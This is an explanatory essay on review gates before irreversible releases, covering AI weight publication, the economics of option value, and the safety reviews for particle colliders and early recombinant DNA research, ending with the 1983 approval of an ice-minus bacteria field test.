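# Review and approval before irreversible AI releases

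## Irreversible releases and what a gate does

An irreversible release is one whose effects the releaser cannot later undo. Examples include letting a self-spreading organism out of a laboratory and publishing the weights of an AI model, which are numbers set during training. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. Physicists and biologists faced the problem of irreversible releases well before AI developers did, and several kinds of institution developed to deal with it. Most include a gate, which is a point at which an act may not proceed until someone has completed a stated review or met a stated condition.

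Some gates use a pre-committed condition, a requirement that a company or state sets before the decision arises. Others leave the judgement until the decision arises, often with help from an advisory scientific body, a panel of experts that assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation but does not decide. Both kinds of gate delay the release, and the case for delay depends on how final the release is and how much anyone can learn by waiting.

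### Ways a release can be final

Every act is irreversible in a trivial sense. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on what it would cost to restore the earlier state and whether anyone could do it on a timescale that matters. He adds that a permanent change justifies special precautions only if it is also large and for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but doesn't call for them.

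When an AI release is irreversible, it may be because the model itself cannot be recalled. Users can download published weights, keep them, and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor their use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a hosting platform can limit access by no longer distributing a model, but this does not affect copies already made. Hardware prices also temporarily limit who can run a model. The paper estimates that the processors needed to run the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 cost at least $200,000 in early 2025, though small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 already ran on a personal computer.

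With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's servers, and the provider can check who its users are, block them and shut down misuse, as Solaiman and colleagues point out. The release is therefore reversible, but the provider cannot undo what a user has already done. If someone uses a hosted model to break into a hospital's network, closing the account the same evening will not bring back the patients' records.

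The last kind of irreversible release is the release of knowledge. Once a developer has shown that a method works and described it, other people can recreate the original even if every copy disappears. Solaiman and colleagues list this among the risks of releasing code and detailed technical papers, because the information that lets a scientist reproduce a result also helps a malicious reader do the same.

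One release can be final in all these ways, as when a company publishes weights together with the recipe. The distinction affects when checks have to happen. A provider of hosted access can run some of its checks after launch because it can still switch the model off. Checks on weights have to be finished before publication. Checks on dangerous knowledge have to come earlier still, before the paper and perhaps before the experiment.

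### The six parts of a gate

Gates take many forms, but the answers to six questions describe any of them. Drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a familiar example.

| Part | What it settles | US drug approval |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which feature of an act or system brings it before the gate | A company wants to sell a new drug |
| Evidence | What the review looks at | Laboratory data and controlled trials in patients |
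| Decider | Whose yes or no settles the matter | The FDA |
| Default | Whether the act proceeds or waits if the review is late or inconclusive | The drug stays off the market |
| Sanction | What happens to someone who goes around the gate | Seizure of the goods, court orders, prosecution |
| Exit | How a restriction ends, loosens or changes | A refused company may return with better data; the FDA may later allow sale without prescription |

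It is easy to confuse the body that makes a decision with the people who advise it. The FDA often consults panels of outside experts, but their votes do not bind it. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although its panel had found the evidence of benefit insufficient.

Review processes differ in what happens when the reviewer does not respond, and this default gets less attention than it deserves. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug sixty days after applying unless the government objected. Congress reversed this in 1962, and companies now need the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. For the earlier step of testing a drug in people, a company may still begin thirty days after filing its plans unless the FDA stops it. An overworked FDA reviewer therefore delays a drug's sale but lets its human trials begin.

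The FDA can take a drug off the market if it turns out to be harmful, so a mistaken approval harms only the patients who took the drug before it was withdrawn. A self-spreading organism or a set of published weights can't be recalled this way, so preventing harm depends more on the gate than it does for drugs.

### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists studying forests and roads worked out the value of delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticized studies of environmental damage for treating uncertain quantities as known. Their example, as Sunstein recounts it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If nobody yet knows what the forest will be worth, and logging would destroy it permanently, it is worth paying something to wait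 and find out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion from a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces each unknown with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

Such a planner leaves out quasi-option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

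Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the argument in its barest form. A landowner chooses in the first period whether to develop a tract (*d* = 1) or leave it alone (*d* = 0). Development now locks in development later. B₁ is the benefit in the first period. B₂, the benefit in the second, depends on whether the land is developed by then and on an unknown quantity θ, which the owner learns when the second period begins. With E for the expected value, the average weighted by probability, the two courses are worth:

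Waiting: V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Developing now: V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

In the first line, E comes before max because an owner who waits sees θ and then takes the better option for that value. Ordinary cost-benefit analysts average first and choose once, which replaces the last term with max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. Fisher remarks that this may seem irrational and that generations of analysts, himself included, have done it anyway. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two, E[max] − max[E]. It is never negative, because choosing with knowledge of θ is on average at least as good as choosing without it. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, so an owner who cares only about the average outcome should still count it.

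Suppose that releasing a model is worth +100 with probability 0.9 and −500 with probability 0.1. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, which is better than not releasing it at all. Now suppose the developer first waits for a review that reveals every bad case, and the delay cuts the benefit of a good release to 90. The developer then releases the model only if the review finds it good, and otherwise gets nothing, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = 81.

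That is a gain of 41. Delay loses a tenth of the benefit in nine cases out of ten, which lowers the expected value by 9. The information raises it by 50, because a developer who waited and learnt nothing would release anyway and end up with 81 − 50 = 31. Waiting is better here because 50 is more than 9. A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting unless it exceeds the loss from delay.

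If the developer could recall a bad model at a loss of only 20, releasing now would be worth 90 − 2 = 88 and would beat waiting. The information gained by waiting would add only 2, while the delay would subtract 9. With these figures, waiting is better only if the loss exceeds 90. Hosted access lowers the loss from a bad release if the provider notices early, and a developer can then reasonably launch first and monitor the model. It does not lower the loss if the first bad use is catastrophic.

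Real reviews miss things. If the review catches a share *d* of the bad cases, waiting is worth 81 − 50(1 − *d*), which exceeds the 40 expected from releasing without review only when *d* is above 0.18. This threshold is low because the possible loss is so large. If a bad release caused a loss of 200 instead of 500, the review would have to catch more than 45 per cent of bad cases to justify the delay. If the loss were above 900, releasing without review would be worse than never releasing, and only a good review could make a net benefit possible.

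False alarms reduce a review's value. A review that caught every bad case but permanently blocked just over half of the good ones would be worse than no review.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that waiting brings new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls Arrow and Fisher's version of this assumption "independent learning": information about the consequences arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This is often doubtful for a new technology, because while some faults show up in laboratory tests, others appear only when many people use it in ways its makers did not foresee. When use is the only way to learn, a pause loses 9 and provides no new information. A staged release may then be better, with steps of growing size or openness and a decision between them, provided that the developer can take back the early steps.

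Staging also complicates the theory, because the 1974 results hold for an all-or-nothing choice. Economists have since debated what happens when the decision maker can choose how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the case for holding back holds more widely than most had thought, but that it fails when, for instance, people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The models also have a single owner of a single forest, whereas one AI developer's restraint may achieve little if another goes ahead.

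Fisher also shows that what writers on finance call the value of an option to postpone an investment is formally the same as what writers on the environment call the value of information. Postponement has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime, and the information has value only if the decision maker can still hold back. Even an excellent review therefore has no value in this sense if its findings arrive after the release, and neither does a long moratorium during which nobody runs any tests.

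### The precautionary principle and the cost of delay

Lawmakers had been working toward a similar idea without the algebra. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts have insisted that the report come before the commitment. This is a weak gate, because officials must examine those commitments but remain free to proceed.

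Sunstein distils such rules into the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who face an irreversible loss of unknown size or likelihood should be willing to pay for an option to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. The right premium depends on the details of the case.

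The principle of keeping options open sometimes favours action. With climate change, carrying on as before is the irreversible course because greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so the principle favours cutting emissions early. For a dangerous AI release, it usually favours holding back.

The main reply is that both acting and delaying can cause irreversible losses. Sunstein observes that if the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people permanently lose the use of that oil during those years. He makes the same argument against the American judge Richard Posner, who had defended early emission cuts as a way of buying an option. The cuts also require investments that can't be recovered, and they may push countries towards nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. The reply is starker for drugs, because the deaths of patients waiting for a useful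 medicine to be approved are as irreversible as deaths caused by a bad one.

Sunstein accepts the reply but keeps the principle, and he thinks that for climate change the losses from waiting are greater. The weighing has to include the likelihood and size of the losses on every side. That seems right, and it fits the worked example, where delay was assumed to do little harm. In that example, waiting for a perfect review stops being worthwhile once the delay has lost about 56 of the 100 that a good release would bring. Holding back a cure for years could lose that much, but holding back a chatbot for a month probably would not.

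Some losses are hard to capture in this kind of sum. Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility, taken from environmental ethics, concerns unique things, such as a species of tiger. People who mourn a species do not think of it as a missing amount of money, and entering the loss as −500 beside a commercial gain of +100 misdescribes what they value. Sunstein does not say that such things are infinitely valuable or always take priority. But a reviewer who accepts his point has to say what would be lost as well as how much, and the decider may reasonably refuse a release even if the sum comes out positive.

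## Safety reviews of particle colliders

Physicists on the Manhattan Project carried out one of the earliest reviews of an experiment that could conceivably have killed everyone. They worried that the heat of an atomic bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to ignite the rest of the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Three of them set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates to 1946, the year after the first bomb test.

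*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) finds the argument convincing, but notes that the three physicists admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way and wanted further work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. LA-602 contains no such figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up. The project's own staff raised the question, did the calculation and went ahead, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work.

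### The Brookhaven review

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. That July *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He raised a different danger, strangelets, and said a disaster was "not plausible", but journalists began to call.

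Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to report on the disaster scenarios. Wilczek had already given his opinion in print. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September and saw no reason for delay.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the published version by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers three scenarios. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might also disturb the vacuum. If empty space is not in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough event could tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively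 charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it consumed the planet.

A strangelet disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk and at least nearly stable in small lumps. The lumps would also have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. The theory of the forces between quarks is well established, but physicists cannot use it to calculate the properties of such complicated matter precisely, so the panel also looked for evidence in nature.

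### The cosmic-ray argument

The safety evidence came from cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space. They have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any accelerator can produce. If *N* comparable collisions have happened without a disaster, the chance of disaster in each is probably not much above 1/*N*. Multiplying this by the number of planned collisions gives an upper bound on the experiment's risk.

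Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. They expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, which puts the risk of it triggering a change in the vacuum below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Strangelets are harder to rule out because a collider could make slower ones than cosmic rays do. RHIC's beams collide head-on with equal momentum, so a particle made in the collision may be almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the particles produced keep moving at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet going that fast would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. The Moon's survival may therefore show only that fast strangelets are harmless.

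Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, fixed the argument by considering cosmic rays of nearly equal energy that occasionally collide head-on in space. A strangelet from such a collision would be slow enough to come to rest in the thin gas between the stars. When the gas collapsed into a new star, the strangelet would convert that star to strange matter, releasing energy on the scale of a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so this cannot happen often. From that rate, they calculated that the chance of making a slow strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ for a single RHIC collision and below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years of running.

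Jaffe and colleagues pointed out another gap. A strangelet that lasted a little longer than a ten-millionth of a second could do damage on Earth, but in space it would decay long before the gas formed a star. They thought this far-fetched, but conceded that "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" existed and that their confidence rested on theory.

Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* observes that CERN could have gained from a delay at its American rival, which makes the team's favourable verdict more credible. But CERN was also planning heavy-ion collisions, which a finding of danger would have threatened too. Dar and colleagues estimated that the safety margin for those collisions was about 50,000 times lower than RHIC's, and suggested more work.

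### How small a risk is small enough

In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven panel described risk bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected that nobody would call a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth comfortable. He multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the true risk equaled the bound. The table shows the same calculation for the revised bounds.

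| Evidence | Bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at the energy of older accelerators (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at the energy of older accelerators (Jaffe and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy (Jaffe and colleagues) | 1, so no limit at all | Everyone |
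| Supernovae, if strangelets destroy the Earth quickly (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae, if they destroy it slowly (Dar and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

The case most similar to RHIC's collisions has the weakest bound. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the strongest bound because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies.

Kent argued that the US government would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a chance of killing everyone with the same expected toll is at least as bad. He derived an annual risk limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ from British rules on nuclear waste, then lowered it to 10⁻²² by counting future generations. He also found an error in the claim by Dar and colleagues that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of catastrophes over that period is one.

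Álvaro De Rújula replied in *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring phrases, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and relied on theory instead, adding that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. These replies have some merit, since a bound is not an estimate and Kent himself accepted that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent looked for further gaps in the empirical argument and said that those he found did not affect the theoretical arguments. But the laboratory had told the public that the evidence from nature was enough by itself, and Kent was right to dispute that.

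Kent also objected to the procedure. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get new approval after the revision. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to the old text. Kent wanted the acceptable risk agreed before anyone proposed an experiment, which would have made it a pre-committed condition, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner went further, calling for a federal board that would review experiments in high-energy physics and other risky fields and could forbid them.

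### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's reviews were more internal. Its management requested a safety report on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring for colliding protons, and a group of physicists delivered it in 2003. Management then commissioned an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of the five people who wrote the update worked in CERN's theory division.

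By then black holes had become the main worry. Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that the LHC could make microscopic ones, and *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) says the 2003 report had relied on their evaporating. Physicists widely expect this because Stephen Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes should radiate energy away, but nobody has observed it. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. As with the RHIC comparison, though, the products of cosmic-ray collisions would have been moving fast, so a stable black hole with no electric charge could have flown straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slow one from the LHC might stay and grow.

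In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) argue that the Earth would be safe even if black holes made in a collider did not evaporate. Quarks carry electric charge, so most black holes made from them would start out charged. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses equivalent to about 7 teraelectronvolts or less, the energy of a single proton in the LHC's beams. The Sun would stop heavier ones, and both bodies have survived for billions of years.

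That left stable black holes that somehow lost their charge. For these, Giddings and Mangano examined white dwarfs and neutron stars, the burnt-out remains of ordinary stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. A black hole's growth rate depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If this distance is under about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom), a black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. The calculation also assumes the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

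Dense stars have another advantage as evidence, because we would still be alive to notice if a distant white dwarf were destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is little evidence of safety, since observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Even if disasters wiped out most planets every 10,000 years, any observers would still find that theirs had been spared.

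This remedy would not work for a change in the vacuum, which would arrive at the speed of light and give no warning. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore based their estimate on when the Earth formed. If disasters often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the reasoning does not work for planetary disasters in general. A strangelet that destroys one planet does not stop another from forming nearby later, so late planets would not become rare.

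CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the laboratory's governing council, checked the 2008 work and, by Johnson's account, called it "proof". CERN itself decided whether to start the machine. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, co-wrote the paper on dense stars and sat on the panel that relied on it. The people best able to judge the risk had spent years hoping to see the results. This does not make the physics wrong, and CERN's staff would have died with everyone else if it had been.

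These reviews placed few formal constraints on the laboratories. Public alarm prompted the review at Brookhaven, and the memory of that alarm prompted CERN's management to seek one. The evidence consisted of physicists' calculations. No rule appears to have made either laboratory wait if its reviewers were late or undecided, so the default was to proceed. Neither laboratory faced a set penalty for skipping the review or had a procedure for reopening it if someone found a mistake. The practice has continued by custom. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

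### The lawsuits

Opponents then went to court. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, a suit in Hawaii over American participation in the LHC, they asked for an injunction against its operation. The judge dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. As an intergovernmental organisation, CERN has immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France. Johnson, a law professor, found that by late 2009 no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

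A court that reached the question would have struggled with it. Judges usually weigh the size of a harm against its probability, but here the possible harm was close to infinite and its probability was in dispute. Every qualified witness also had a stake in the outcome, either a career in physics or their own survival. Johnson suggests that judges could instead look at how the safety case was produced, which they can assess without settling the physics. They could examine how firm the theory was, how carefully the scientists had worked, and whether bias or group loyalty could have affected them.

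### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the difficulty into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument holds, and the second the case where it fails. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then:

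P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The risk is about 1 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller stated figure would hardly reduce the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but with the same chance of a flaw, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. The formula applies equally to a safety case for training a powerful AI model.

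A 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a high estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals' papers do. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Experts have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety argument ignored the bias from our own survival.

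The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of its value. For the LHC, they imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the argument. This risk would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, which they thought too bold to assume without a further argument. A physicist could fairly answer that a flaw in a safety argument does not cause a collider to produce strangelets. If the risk were 1 in a billion whether or not the argument held, the total would also be 1 in a billion. The formula therefore shows that reviewers also need to estimate the risk if their main argument fails, not that the collider was dangerous.

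A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the second argument in the example also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues credit Giddings and Mangano with combining arguments in this way, since the argument from dense stars still holds if the theory of evaporation is wrong. However, arguments are rarely fully independent. Kent notes that the bounds drawn from nature also depend on theoretical assumptions, and the same misunderstanding of physics could undermine both arguments.

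Ord and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the calculations independently. They also wanted one team to argue that there was a danger and another to try to assess the risk objectively, with each criticising the other in turn. They thought the 2008 report should not be the final assessment of the LHC, and that any further assessment needed people from outside theoretical physics. CERN started the collider in September 2008.

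## Recombinant DNA and the first field release of engineered bacteria

In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone had shown them to be harmful, whereas the collider laboratories kept working while physicists reviewed the danger. The biologists' experiments used recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different species. A scientist takes a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme and inserts a piece of DNA from another organism. The scientist then puts the closed loop into a living bacterium, which copies the loop whenever it divides.

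Researchers usually put the recombinant DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with bacteria that cause disease. If an altered strain escaped, it might spread a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus, and nobody could retrieve it. Scientists at a 1973 conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The Academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus.

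### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. They also asked for an international meeting and a government advisory committee.

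The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". The letter's signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the 150 people there included 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should resume, behind barriers matched to its estimated risk. The barriers would be strictest at the start and change as knowledge improved.

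Some experiments still had to wait, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. For the rest, the main new idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues conceded that risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and that little was known about how laboratory strains fared outdoors. They wanted experiments to find out, and regular meetings to raise or lower the risk levels.

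### The NIH guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar. The committee gave scientific advice, and the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, made the decisions. He issued the guidelines in June 1976, and NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

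The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures. In P3, air flowed inwards through the whole laboratory, and in P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and that does not normally settle in the gut. EK2 required a weakened version in which the inserted DNA had at most a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving in nature. EK3 required further tests to confirm this.

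The table shows the rules for putting random fragments of an organism's DNA into K-12.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Adult monkeys, apes or humans | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Adult fish, reptiles and amphibians, if not highly toxic | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants, if free of disease and dangerous products | P2 with EK1 |
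| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

DNA from closer relatives of humans needed stronger containment because it was more likely to carry viruses that could infect the scientists, and because a protein made from it, such as a hormone, was more likely to act on the human body. The first row also shows that a laboratory could use a less thoroughly tested strain if it had stronger physical containment.

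The evidence behind these levels was thin. The committee wrote that the hazards could for now be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". It voted 8 to 4, for example, to set a lower level for DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates. Experiments had to wait until the committee approved the system they needed. When the guidelines came out, it had approved only one EK2 system and no EK3 system, and Fredrickson acknowledged that experiments needing EK3 were under a moratorium.

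NIH banned five kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. An earlier draft had allowed release after tests that left no reasonable doubt of safety. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the committee, wanted more specific tests and a review before each release. Fredrickson chose a ban because he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon have an organism widely accepted as worth releasing. The ban therefore had little downside at first, and he expected to revisit it once benefits to farming were close.

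### Who had to comply

Whether an experiment needed review depended on its funding as well as its biology. The original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies adopted them, and in 1978 NIH extended them to every recombinant DNA experiment at any institution that received NIH money for such research. A company using its own money could still ignore them.

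Congress tried to close this gap. The NIH official Bernard Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977, none of which reached a vote of the full House or Senate (*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, 1983). Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and from 1980 NIH had a formal procedure for checking their work. Some cities and two states made the rules compulsory for everyone.

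NIH could punish violations by withdrawing federal money. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost several grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the approval he needed at home. This penalty could not deter companies that had no federal grants.

### Loosening the rules

At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the K-12 bacterium was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. This was the first argument for relaxing the guidelines, which the committee had already begun revising that spring. NIH adopted a final version in December 1978 after two rounds of public comment and a hearing. The revision lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those that NIH considered safest.

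It also created a regular procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, where the committee debated it in public and voted. An NIH official then made the decision. By Talbot's account, NIH changed the guidelines about every three months from then until 1982, mostly by lowering containment levels, exempting more experiments and requiring fewer prior approvals.

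NIH published its formal plan for studying the risks only in 1979, after the first major relaxation of its guidelines. Some experiments were already under way. In one, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into the K-12 strain of E. coli and found the altered bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus. By 1983, Talbot wrote, laboratories had made millions of recombinant strains and no actual hazard had been demonstrated.

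He worked for the agency whose rules he was describing, but the record was good evidence for the work it covered. Most of that work used a feeble strain kept indoors, so the record was much weaker evidence about a hardier organism that scientists meant to spread on a field.

### The ice-minus bacteria

*Pseudomonas syringae*, a common bacterium on leaves, makes a protein that helps ice crystals form just below freezing. Without such bacteria, many plants can get a few degrees colder before frost damages them. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for the protein. They hoped the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would displace the natural ones when sprayed on crops.

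The 1978 revision had already given the NIH director the power to waive the ban on release, after public notice and advice from the committee, if a proposal presented "no significant risk to health or the environment". The director had promised to ask the committee for clearer standards, but according to the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), these "never emerged". NIH had approved two earlier releases of altered crops, but the scientists never carried them out.

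Lindow and Panopoulos applied in September 1982 to spray potatoes, tomatoes and beans with engineered bacteria at six sites. Committee members asked about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall, since ice-forming bacteria may also help to start rain. The committee voted 7 to 5 for the plan, with two abstentions, but the director postponed approval. The scientists then proposed one site instead of six. In April 1983 the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the test that June.

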